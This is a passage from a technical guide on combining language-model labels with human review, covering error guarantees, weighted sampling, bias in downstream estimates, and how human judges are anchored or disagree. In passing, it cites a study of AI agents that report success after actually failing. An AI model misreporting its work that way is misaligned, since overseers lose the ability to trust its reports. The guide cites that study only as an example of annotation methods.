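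PAC labelling's guarantee covers only the collection the team sampled. Next month's comments may contain new slang or a new topic, and an update to the labelling model can change both its labels and its scores. When Huang and colleagues set a 10% error limit using ordinary photographs and applied it to photographs with altered brightness, the error among accepted labels rose to about 11.7%. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, but still met their targets in more than 90% of runs. Both changes were fairly mild. A team that labels comments every month should draw a new sample each time.

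Human mistakes undermine the guarantee and add to the labeling work. Suppose people give the wrong label 4% of the time. In the worked example, the model's labels are kept for 300 of the sampled comments, and 285 of these labels are right. People would wrongly reject about 11 of the 285, which raises the error count from 15 to about 26 and the bound from 4.3% to 6.8%. The cutoff then fails, so people have to label more comments, and about 4% of those labels will be wrong too. When a person and the model make the same mistake on a comment, the procedure counts the wrong label as correct.

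Poor scores, by contrast, don't weaken the guarantee, but they mean people have to label more examples. With a sample of 500 and the same 85% accuracy, people would have to label about 79% of the comments if the scores were random, 49% at an AUROC of 0.75, 33% at 0.85 and 12% if the ranking were perfect. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet with a 5% error limit. Their method accepted 64% of the correct labels when it used the label probability as the score, but only 12% when it used a score that separated right labels from wrong ones poorly. The error among accepted labels was about 5% both times.

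A dataset can meet its error limit and still have many wrong labels in a small group. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 comments are in a dialect that the model misreads with high confidence, and half of their labels are wrong. Those 100 errors are 1% of the dataset, and a sample of 500 would contain about five of them. The same problem can affect a rare label. The worked example leaves about 300 errors in the dataset. If all of them were hateful comments labelled harmless, 30% of the 1,000 hateful comments would be mislabelled, and the dataset would still be well within the 5% limit.

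A team that cares about a particular group has to set a separate limit for it. Huang and colleagues describe a version of their method that does this for several groups at once, but each group needs its own human-labelled examples. For a group of 200 comments, having people label all of them is often simpler.

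## Sampling human labels to estimate a quantity without bias

A dataset can meet a 5% error limit and still give a misleading average. If 5% of the labels are wrong and all of those are hateful comments labelled harmless, a true share of 30% hateful comments will appear as 25%. A team that wants to know the share of hateful comments, or how it differs between two forums, needs an estimate that is right on average and an accurate margin of error.

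### How reviewing only uncertain labels biases the result

Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 comments are hateful. The labelling model gives 8,000 of its labels a high probability and the other 2,000 a lower one. The error rate is 5% among the high-probability labels and 40% among the rest.

| Model's labels | Comments | Hateful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 8,000 | 350 | 50 |
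| Uncertain | 2,000 | 250 | 550 |

The model misses 600 hateful comments and wrongly flags 600 harmless ones. These errors cancel, so its estimate of 30% happens to be correct. If people review half of the 2,000 uncertain comments and correct the errors, the estimate falls to 28.5%. If they review all of them, it falls to 27%. The estimate gets worse even though every correction is right, because people remove false flags that had offset the misses among the confident labels. Averaging only the human labels is even less accurate. If 900 of the uncertain comments are hateful, that average is 45%.

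A comparison between groups can go wrong in the same way. Suppose half the comments come from each of two forums, and 30% are hateful in both. All 350 confident misses involve slang from the first forum, and the 50 confident false flags split evenly. After people have reviewed every uncertain comment, the measured rate is 23.5% for the first forum and 30.5% for the second. In a regression of the label on the forum, this seven-point difference would be highly significant, although the true rates are equal.

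Even highly accurate machine labels can produce a biased estimate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. The usual formula for an interval's width accounts for chance variation in which texts are in the dataset but not for labelling errors, so adding more machine-labelled texts only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

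### Weighting each correction

The repair is the method of Zrnic and Candès, which chooses comments for review by lottery. Each comment $i$ has a known chance of review, $\pi_i$, which is never zero. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the model labels the comment hateful and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i$ be the label a person would give. The indicator $\xi_i$ is 1 if the lottery picks the comment and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated share is

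$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - f_i)\right)$$

A comment that nobody reviews contributes the model's label. A reviewed comment contributes the model's label plus the correction, multiplied by $1/\pi_i$. Since $\xi_i$ is 1 with probability $\pi_i$, the average of $\xi_i/\pi_i$ over many lotteries is 1, so the average contribution is

$$f_i + (Y_i - f_i) = Y_i$$

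The model's label cancels out on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. If $\pi_i$ were zero, no human would ever label comment $i$, and any error in the model's label for it would stay in the estimate.

This technique, inverse-probability weighting, is much older than language models. Zrnic and Candès combine it with a model's uncertainty scores and call the result active inference. In the example, suppose each confident label has a 7.3% chance of review and each uncertain one has a 20.7% chance. Among the confident labels, people will find about 26 misses and 4 false flags on average, a net correction of 22. This is divided by the 7.3% chance of review, which multiplies it by 13.7 and adds about 300 hateful comments to the estimate. Among the uncertain labels, they will find about 52 misses and 114 false flags, a net correction of −62. This is multiplied by 4.8,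 which removes about 300. The two corrections cancel, so the estimate stays at the correct figure of 30%.

The weighted values are useful only when added together. Among the comments people happen to review, one that the model confidently missed gets a value of 13.7 and one that it confidently flagged by mistake gets −12.7, so neither value can serve as the comment's label.

A team that has always reviewed the lowest-scoring comments first can keep doing so for part of its budget, as long as it samples from the remaining comments at random. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) states that its own method can use a fixed rule for what to check first only if every other item has a minimum chance of being sampled. The team must also record each comment's chance of selection at the time of the draw, because it can't reconstruct the weights from a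 list of reviewed comments.

### The square-root rule

The chances of review determine how much the estimate varies from one lottery to the next. The variance of $\xi_i$ is $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$. Dividing by $\pi_i^2$ because of the weight gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)$$

This is the uncertainty about the share in these 10,000 comments. If the comments are a sample from a larger population, the team has to add the variance of $Y$ divided by $n$.

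The chances have to add up to the budget, so raising one means lowering another. If $e_i^2$ is the expected squared error of label $i$, a small increase in $\pi_i$ reduces the sum in proportion to $e_i^2/\pi_i^2$. At the best allocation this gain is the same for every comment, since otherwise the team could improve the estimate by moving some chance from one comment to another. So $\pi_i$ has to be proportional to $e_i$:

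$$\pi_i \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y_i - f_i)^2 \mid x_i\right]}$$

where $x_i$ is the comment. With two labels, the squared error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its expected value is the chance that the label is wrong. A label that is eight times as likely to be wrong should therefore have only about 2.8 times the chance of review.

In the example, the square roots of 0.05 and 0.40 are 0.224 and 0.632. Scaling them to a budget of 1,000 gives chances of 7.3% and 20.7%. The table compares this rule with three others.

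| Chance of review | Confident labels | Uncertain labels | Variance relative to uniform | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every comment | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Square root of the error rate | 7.3% | 20.7% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Proportional to the error rate | 4.2% | 33.3% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Square-root weights swapped | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.04 | 1.48 |

The square-root rule has about 25% less variance than uniform review, which would need about 1,290 human labels to match it. This saving is useful but modest. Most of the benefit comes from using the model's labels at all, since averaging 1,000 random human labels without them would give a standard error of about 1.4 points.

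Swapping the two weights, so that people mostly check labels that are probably right, roughly doubles the variance. The estimate is still unbiased because the weights still match each example's chance of being selected.

More surprisingly, the third row shows that making the chance of review proportional to the chance of error does no better than uniform review. With right-or-wrong labels, the two rules always have the same variance, provided no chance of review exceeds 1, because uniform review checks doubtful labels too rarely and proportional review checks them too often.

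Published rules often use the error probability without the square root. For classification, Zrnic and Candès set the chance of review proportional to least confidence, then mix this rule with uniform review to keep the chances from getting too small. In the example, an equal mix gives chances of 7.1% and 21.7%, very close to the square-root rule, so the whole gain over uniform review comes from the mixing.

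### Keeping the weights under control

Very small chances of review make the estimate unstable. If the model is almost certain about a comment and the rule gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of review, a single correction counts 1,000 times and moves the estimated share by ten percentage points. In most samples, nobody will review that comment, and the estimate will look more precise than it is.

Giving every comment a minimum chance of review limits how much any one correction can count. In the example, mixing any rule equally with uniform review keeps every comment's chance at 5% or higher, so no correction counts more than 20 times. This has little downside if the scores are good. It also means that people see some of the model's most confident labels, as they would in a random audit.

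A team can also let early human labels determine how far to trust the scores. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* uses a first batch of labels to estimate where the model makes errors, then picks a point between uniform review and the original rule:

$$\pi_i^{(\rho)} \propto \pi_i^{\,1-\rho}\left(\pi^{\text{unif}}\right)^{\rho}$$

Review is uniform at $\rho = 1$ and follows the original rule at $\rho = 0$. The method also accounts for mistakes in the estimated errors, so it moves closer to uniform review when the first batch is small.

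On three text tasks labelled by GPT-4o, the original rule, which made the chance of human review proportional to 1 minus the stated confidence, often gave wide intervals. The tuned rule was essentially never worse than uniform review or the original rule, and was sometimes much better than both. The missing square root probably explains part of the difference. If $1 - \text{confidence}$ were the chance of error, the halfway point, $\rho = 0.5$, would be exactly the square-root rule.

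### Regressions and other quantities

The same correction works for regression. Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, computes a corrected value for every text and uses these values in place of the labels:

1. People label texts drawn with known, non-zero chances.
2. The program divides all the texts into groups, typically five.
3. For each group, it trains a small model on the human-labelled texts in the other groups. The small model predicts the human label from the language model's label and any other information about the text.
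4. It adds the weighted human correction to each prediction, as in the formula for a share.
5. It solves the usual regression equations with the corrected values as the outcome.

Training on the other groups keeps a text's own human label from influencing its prediction. The small model also corrects part of the language model's error before any weighting. If people reject 30% of the language model's "hateful" labels, the small model's prediction for such a comment will be about 0.7 instead of 1, which leaves less error for the weighted corrections to remove.

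Egami and colleagues tested this on 17 labelling tasks, using labels from Flan-UL2 and 100 human labels per task. On misinformation, where the model was 78% accurate, the estimate from its labels alone missed the true share by 9 points, and the 95% interval almost never contained the true share. The corrected interval contained it 96% of the time. The correction also reduced the typical error to 4.3 points, from 5.0 with the human labels alone, which is as much as adding about 35 human labels would. On toxicity, where the model was only 57% accurate, the typical error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 points, so the corrected model labels did no harm but added little information.

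Some texts affect a regression coefficient more than others, regardless of the model's confidence. Suppose the team compares 1,000 comments from a small forum with 9,000 from a large one. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 100 from the small forum. Labeling 500 from each would estimate the difference about as precisely as labeling 2,800 at random, even without a language model. The optimal rule for regression therefore multiplies the square root of the expected squared error by the text's influence on the coefficient.

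*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the approach from simple averages to measures computed over pairs or larger sets of examples, such as the Gini index of income inequality.

All of these methods remove bias relative to the human labels, so they don't correct reviewers' mistakes. Chew and Williams address this by randomly selecting some of the reviewed texts for an expert to check. They use the expert's corrections, weighted according to each text's chance of going to the expert, to correct the reviewers' labels, and then use those to correct the model's. In their experiments, this had 10–17% less error than using the expert labels alone, provided the reviewers' labels were informative.

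### Confidence-driven inference

Gligorić and colleagues combined these ideas for language models in confidence-driven inference. GPT-4o labels every text and states its confidence in a two-step process. The team trains a small model on the human labels to predict the squared error from this confidence, and updates it after every 50 or 100 labels. The chance that a human reviews a text is based on the square root of the predicted squared error.

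They tested the method on five quantities, with 500 human labels for each. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of intervals should contain the value from the fully human-labelled dataset. Effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a model, so with a gain of 30%, 500 labels give the precision of 650.

| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, uniform review | Coverage, GPT-4o's labels alone |
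|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on perceived politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on perceived politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and concern about global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

Confidence-driven intervals contained the reference value 91% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o's labels alone did well only when estimating the share of right-leaning articles. On the global warming task, where GPT-4o agreed best with people, its labels gave an association in the wrong direction. Overall agreement is therefore a poor indicator of whether a regression on the labels can be trusted.

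The gains are harder to interpret. The confidence-driven method adjusted the weight given to GPT-4o's labels, whereas the method with uniform review always gave them full weight, so the difference between the two columns reflects this adjustment as well as the choice of texts. For the two shares, both methods gained, and the confidence-driven one gained only 9 and 3 points more. The 319% gain is for a regression coefficient, where the method also favours influential texts, so much of that gain may be unrelated to confidence.

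The adjustment is called power tuning. For a share, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\lambda f_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \lambda f_i)\right)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is the earlier formula, and at $\lambda = 0$ it doesn't use the model's labels. The model's labels cancel out on average for any fixed $\lambda$, so the team can choose the value with the smallest estimated variance.

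Power tuning matters most for rare labels. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 comments are hateful, and the model again misses 600 and wrongly flags 600. With 1,000 uniform reviews, the standard error is 1.04 points at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.95 at $\lambda = 0$, so trusting the model fully is worse than ignoring it. The best value of $\lambda$ is 0.4, the share of the model's "hateful" labels that are right, and it lowers the standard error to 0.87. That is only slightly better than the 0.90 from a plain average of the reviewed labels.

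This protects a team against bad labels, but not against poorly chosen review probabilities. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that if the stated confidence is misleading, the estimate can be less precise than one from uniformly sampled human labels. When they added random noise to the confidence scores on the global warming task, the gain shrank but stayed above that of uniform review. They attribute the remaining advantage to power tuning.

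They used stated confidence because post-training damages the calibration of token probabilities. But the small model that predicts errors already recalibrates its input, so the label probability could replace stated confidence without any other change to the method. This would remove the need for the second request, and for open-weight models it would probably also separate errors from correct labels better. A minimum chance of review would be even more important, because label probabilities are so often close to 1.

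Label probabilities can also replace the model's labels in the formula. If the model gives "hateful" a calibrated probability of 0.6, using 0.6 for $f_i$ instead of 1 reduces the expected squared error from 0.40 to 0.24. With calibrated probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 in the two groups of the main example, this would lower the standard error from 0.90 to 0.81 points on the same budget. If the probabilities are badly calibrated, the estimate is still unbiased, but the gain may disappear.

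### False findings and missed effects

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how labelling errors affect a study's conclusions. They define LLM hacking as reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They judged each conclusion against the result of the same test on human labels for the whole dataset.

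Deliberate manipulation was easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference, and the figure was still 70% with only the seven best models. Honest researchers also ran a high risk of reaching wrong conclusions. With GPT-4o's labels alone, 26% of the tests that should have shown no difference showed one. Tests using those labels also missed 32% of the real differences and got the direction wrong for another 4%.

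When Baumann and colleagues replaced some of the model's labels with human ones and analysed the mixture without a correction, the false positive rate stayed at 30–38%, far above the 5% that the test should allow. Confidence-driven inference reduced it to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often than the uncorrected ones did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only the human labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average.

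Baumann and colleagues found little difference between three ways of choosing texts for humans to label: random sampling, taking the texts with the lowest stated confidence, and the sampling rule from confidence-driven inference. They also applied design-based supervised learning to the lowest-confidence texts, but the method's guarantee doesn't hold there because the other texts had no chance of being chosen for human review.

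### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gligorić and colleagues measured the width of an interval, while Baumann and colleagues counted yes-or-no conclusions. A substantial gain on the first measure can barely change the second. For example, suppose the share of hateful comments is 30% in one forum and 40% in another. A test on the full 10,000 human labels will almost certainly detect the difference. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level would detect it with fewer labels, split evenly between the forums.

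| Human labels | Detected with human labels alone | Detected with a 30% gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 22% |
| 500 | 65% | 77% |

With 100 human labels, even a valid method misses about four in five such differences. The uncorrected mixture detects more because it counts thousands of machine labels as human labels, which is also why it reports so many differences that don't exist. The valid method misses more mostly because its intervals are wide enough to reflect the actual uncertainty.

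The overall risk that Baumann and colleagues report obscures this trade-off because it averages the false positive rate with the combined rate of missed and reversed differences. GPT-4o's labels alone score 31%, and a corrected analysis with 5% false positives and 60% misses would score about 33%. Despite the similar scores, the choice matters to a team about to announce a new finding. The corrected analysis will often leave the team with no clear evidence, while relying on GPT-4o's labels alone will often lead it to announce something false.

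The small effect of sampling is also unsurprising. In the worked example, even the best rule, which knows the error rates exactly, improves on uniform review only as much as adding about 29% more labels would. Baumann and colleagues relied on stated confidence, which earlier comparisons found to be little better than chance for small models, and many of their 18 models were small. None was newer than spring 2025, so current models would probably make fewer errors and state their confidence more usefully.

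Human labels alone beat the corrected estimates at 1,000 labels, which is harder to explain because power tuning should keep the model's labels from making the estimate worse. That guarantee holds for large samples and for a given set of review chances. With smaller samples, the program estimates $\lambda$ and the error model from the same few human labels, and uneven weights add noise. This result is a good reason to also compute the estimate from human labels alone, and to choose between the two by a rule fixed in advance.

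The team should fix the model and prompt in advance, as it would a review threshold, because a correction keeps the false positive rate near 5% for a single analysis but not when the team runs twenty and reports the most striking. It should then calculate how many human labels it needs. Detecting the ten-point difference between the forums four times out of five takes about 700 plain human labels, or about 540 if the model's labels and the sampling rule together yield a 30% gain.

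## Collecting human judgements on the selected examples

All of these methods treat the human label as correct. That assumption is weakest for the comments people see first, because a low label probability can reflect either a gap in the model's knowledge or disagreement among people. Suppose the model gives two comments a 0.5 probability of being hateful. The first contains a slang insult the model doesn't detect, and 98 of 100 people would call it hateful. The second is a bitter joke on which 100 people would split evenly. One human label almost certainly settles the first comment, but a second judge would contradict the label on the joke half the time.

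Researchers call uncertainty from the model's lack of information epistemic, and uncertainty from the comment's ambiguity aleatoric. More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, estimates it with the same formula as BALD, one of the selection methods in the TikTok study, but applies the formula to people's votes. The formula subtracts the disagreement expected among people from the total entropy. The result, $I$, is how much one more label should reveal about how the votes on a comment would split.

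Lail tried ranking by $I$ on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human judgements each. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the votes, and each pair started with up to ten human labels. Collecting more labels for the top tenth of pairs removed 15.0 units of error from the estimated vote shares. Ranking by entropy removed 8.2, no better than the 8.3 from choosing at random. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so most of the gain from $I$ came from accounting for how many labels each pair already had. Label counts don't help a team that has no labels yet and must learn from people which comments are ambiguous.

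### Telling ambiguity from ignorance

The team can start by having five judges label each of 100 low-probability comments. The votes on any one comment are weak evidence:

| Vote | If 90% of people agree | If people split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 59% | 6% |
| 4–1 | 33% | 31% |
| 3–2 | 8% | 63% |

A 4–1 vote is about equally likely in both cases. Over the whole group, though, the team can count how often two judges of the same comment agree. If a share $p$ of people would choose one label, two random judges agree with probability

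$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Suppose the model gives "hateful" a probability of about 0.60 on all 100 comments, and 60% of all votes are for "hateful". If every comment split people 60–40, pairs of judges would agree 52% of the time. If people were unanimous on each comment, with 60 hateful and 40 harmless, pairs would always agree. The share of votes for "hateful" is 60% in both cases, so comparing it with the model's probability can't distinguish them. If pairs agree 76% of the time, halfway between the two, about half of the model's uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the comments and half from the model's inability to tell hateful comments from harmless ones. Judges' careless mistakes also lower agreement, so this method somewhat overstates the ambiguity.

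The model's uncertainty can't replace this pilot. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* gave reason to doubt that it matches human disagreement about emotions, and *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) finds that it does not fully match human disagreement in content moderation either.

Some ambiguity comes from the instructions, and a clearer guideline can remove it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled texts from 14 political science studies themselves and compared their labels with those of 13 models. For one task with poor agreement, they rewrote the guideline with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. Their agreement with each other rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Several recent models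 came close to that level, but two small ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

This was a single task, and the same three people relabelled texts they had already seen. A team should therefore revise its guideline using half of the pilot and test it on the other half. If the judges now agree and the model's probabilities move away from 0.5, the guideline was causing the disagreement. If the judges still disagree, the comments themselves are probably ambiguous.

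Often a single unstated rule causes most of the disagreement between annotators. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo, the language-learning company, labels short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker. Annotators for different languages had disagreed about whether a sentence like "My wife is smart" shows that the speaker is male. After the team ruled out guessing a speaker's gender from their partner's, the new gender labels agreed almost perfectly with the old ones in Japanese and Italian but hardly better than chance in English and Chinese.

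### Where models and people both struggle

Several small studies suggest that models make more errors where people are unsure. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested whether models could tell if a written explanation cited a particular factor, such as an applicant's gender, as a reason for a decision. Two of the researchers labelled 100 cases and marked how sure they were. GPT-5.2 disagreed with them on 3 of the 79 clear cases (4%) and 6 of the 21 uncertain ones (29%). Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed on 4 of the clear cases (5%) and 10 of the uncertain ones (48%).

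With only 21 uncertain cases, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's error rate on them runs from about 11% to 52%. The reference labels are also least reliable on these cases, so some of the six "errors" may be defensible readings. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a 2026 study of AI agents that report success after failing, found a similar pattern. It compared one person's labels with those of a text-matching program on 200 cases, and 11 of the 17 disagreements were on cases the person had marked ambiguous.

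Nakamura and colleagues called a text clear if two of them agreed on it, then compared each model's label with the third person's. In the seven studies where people agreed more, models matched the third person on 89% of clear texts and 66% of the others. The models also disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided people. So a team that sends people the comments that models disagree on will collect many ambiguous ones.

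Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to calculate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. Two graduate students labelled 40 examples from each of four education datasets, and the main results use 20 of them. If the students are wrong on a share $h$ of examples and the model on a share $m$, the estimate is

$$\text{error due to the task} = \frac{h}{h+m} \times m$$

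and the rest is the model's own error. Xu and colleagues apply this separately to labels that are one step off on a rating scale and to larger errors. GPT-5 made fewer errors of its own than GPT-3.5, while the error due to the task changed by less than one percentage point. Better prompts had a similar effect.

Part of this result comes from the formula itself. If people are wrong on 10% of examples and a better model lowers the error rate from 40% to 30%, the error due to the task only falls from 8% to 7.5%, whichever examples the new model gets right. The formula doesn't account for whether people and the model get the same examples wrong. Comparing votes and model labels example by example, as Nakamura and colleagues do, is a better test.

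*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) has two people read a model's explanation for its label in each case and answer whether the reasoning is correct and whether any point is debatable. If both find nothing debatable, the case counts as a dataset labelling error when they agree the reasoning is correct, and as a model failure when they agree it is incorrect. The remaining cases count as ambiguous unless an annotator made a mistake. Such mistakes were common, since a second round changed 65 annotations across 106 cases. The questions are useful for studying errors, but they require people to read the model's argument before they judge.

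### One judge or several

For correcting a dataset, one judge per comment is usually the best use of the budget. Suppose half of the 1,000 lowest-scored comments have wrong labels and each judge is right 90% of the time. One judge per comment reduces the number of wrong labels from 500 to about 100. If three judges vote on each of 333 comments instead, the majority is right 97% of the time, but the number of wrong labels falls by only about 157.

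The same is true when estimating an average from a random sample. With $B$ judgements in total and $k$ judges per comment, the variance is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{k\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{B}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the vote share from one comment to another and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of votes on the same comment. Only the first part grows with $k$, so one judge per comment is best. If the two variances are 0.15 and 0.06, using three judges per comment takes 2.4 times as many judgements for the same precision.

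Evaluation studies support rating more items over collecting more ratings per item, but only for some purposes. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rating many documents once gives more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that more items work better for measuring which model wins more often, but more ratings per item work better for measures based on the size of rating errors or on the whole distribution of ratings.

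It is therefore worth paying several judges per comment when the vote share matters. With five votes, the share has a standard error of about 22 percentage points when judges are evenly split and 13 points when 90% agree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide opinion. Extra votes make the estimate of the split more precise, but they don't reveal a correct label that the first five missed.

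A practical compromise is to have one judge label most comments and three to five label a random subset. The team should assign comments to judges at random, so that one unusually strict judge doesn't label an entire forum.

A study should store every vote with an anonymous code for the judge, because researchers can calculate a majority label from the votes but can't recover the votes from the label. Using vote shares instead of majority labels can change the result. If 40% of people would call each comment in a collection hateful, the average vote share is 40%, but no comment has a hateful majority.

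Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing ambiguous texts into a category. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 comments are clearly hateful, 6,500 are clearly harmless and 1,000 could reasonably go either way. The share of hateful comments is then between 25% and 35%. To avoid reviewing every comment, the researchers use disagreement between models to estimate which are ambiguous, then correct this estimate with human judgements on a random sample.

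An expert is most useful when judges lack knowledge, for instance of coded slang or the law. If the judges understand the comment and still disagree, the expert's label is only another opinion, unless the expert also writes a rule for similar cases. At Duolingo, one annotator labelled the examples in each language, and a senior expert checked a random sample and some of the examples where the annotator and the model disagreed.

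### Keeping easy examples in the queue

Judges who see only the lowest-scored comments may assume every comment is a trick question and look for hidden meanings in plain ones. The team can avoid this by making perhaps one comment in ten easy and shuffling the order separately for each judge. The easy comments should cover every label. The best source is comments that received unanimous votes in the pilot, because the model sometimes gives a high probability to the wrong label.

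Nakamura and colleagues gave each of 165 crowdworkers the ten texts on which models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, but did not test whether this mix changed anyone's judgement. Easy comments can also reveal inattention. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave each annotator two check questions that nearly everyone had answered the same way in an earlier test, and 11.6% of the answers to these were wrong.

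### Hiding the model's label

The main purpose of that experiment was to measure anchoring, the pull of a displayed suggestion on a person's judgement. Schroeder and colleagues recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Five people labelled each excerpt, either unaided or with suggestions from a language model. These are the results for 200 excerpts about health and vaccines in New York:

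| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between majority labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's measured F1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 of 0.79 is for suggestions shown as plain text. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect. Suggestions also changed the apparent findings, with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, going from 4 excerpts to 19. People didn't work faster with suggestions, though the extra time they took may be due to an added question about the quality of the suggestions.

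Some of the shift may be real improvement. With 20 possible themes, people can overlook one until a suggestion points it out. Gao and colleagues found that people doing routine labelling rarely applied a label wrongly but often missed about half of the cases they should have marked, although the examples were chosen partly because the model disagreed with the old labels. Schroeder and colleagues can't tell whether annotators were correcting omissions or deferring to the suggestions. Their annotators were also crowdworkers on a subjective task, and experts may be less easily swayed.

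Either way, labels people give after seeing the model's answer are a poor test of the model. In the earlier threshold example, the cutoff of 0.95 failed because the random sample contained 20 errors. If judges swayed by the model's answers had missed five of those errors, the upper bound would have dropped from 5.4% to 4.3%, and the team would have wrongly accepted the cutoff.

Anchoring isn't limited to subjective tasks. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for carbon emission figures in company reports. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. When people had to enter the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, they accepted more wrong suggestions, so agreeing with the model should never take less work than disagreeing. The simplest way to ensure this is to have every judge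 choose a label from the full list.

The team should hide the model's label and its probability until the judge has answered. Gao and colleagues did this, as did the study of agents that falsely report success, but neither tested how much it helps. The two annotators in *PremiseCheck* (2026) worked alone, saw the comments in different random orders and never saw GPT-5.5's labels. They disagreed on 38 of 178 comments.

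After a judge answers, the team can show them the model's label and let them reconsider, which may catch omissions. The team should store both answers and use only the first to measure accuracy. Asking judges to reconsider only when they disagree with the model biases the results, because every change of mind then favours the model. The team can avoid this by sending the comment to a second judge who sees neither answer.

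### When the model is more accurate than the judges

A human "correction" can replace a right label with a wrong one. Suppose there are two labels, the model is right with probability $q$, the judge is right with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the judge is right is

$$\frac{a(1-q)}{a(1-q) + q(1-a)}$$

For a judge who is right 85% of the time:

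| Chance that the model's label is right | Chance that the judge is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 60% | 79% |
| 85% | 50% |
| 95% | 23% |

A single judge improves the dataset only where the model's chance of being right is below the judge's accuracy. This is usually true of the lowest-scored comments, but it becomes less likely as the team raises its review threshold. To find the point where the two are equal, the team needs recalibrated probabilities and the judges' accuracy on comments of similar difficulty, which is probably lower than their overall accuracy.

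Above the crossover, the team can ask a second judge whenever the first disagrees with the model. If the model's label has a 95% chance of being right, one rejection is not enough to change it. If two independent judges both reject it, the judges have about a 63% chance of being right, so the team can change the label.

This situation is already common with crowdworkers. In Nakamura and colleagues' comparison, crowdworkers agreed with the three researchers less than recent models did, and the crowdworkers in the TikTok study agreed only moderately with each other. Careful reviewers also make mistakes. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, one reviewer accidentally left a whole entry blank, so the reviewed text had a character error rate of 0.018, higher than the 0.014 of the better model's unreviewed text.

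Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels should not automatically take precedence over a model's. Their evidence against relying on single crowd judgements is strong, but their evidence against relying on trained annotators is weaker, because the three researchers deliberately did no practice rounds and never discussed difficult cases. A team can test its own judges by giving experts about 100 comments on which a judge and the model disagreed, showing the two labels in random order without saying which is the model's. If the experts choose the model's label for 70 of them, single judgements are adding errors, and the team should require a second judge before changing a label.

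## Finding confident errors that are never sent to a person

Even perfect judges can correct only the labels they review. Suppose the labelling model mislabels 1,000 of the 10,000 comments, and people review the 3,000 with the lowest scores and find 850 of the errors. The other 150 are confident errors among the 7,000 comments that nobody checks, so 2.1% of the unreviewed labels are wrong.

This error rate may be acceptable, but the usual procedure gives the team no way to measure or reduce it. Brunello and colleagues, for example, had people check model-approved items last, and only if they had time.

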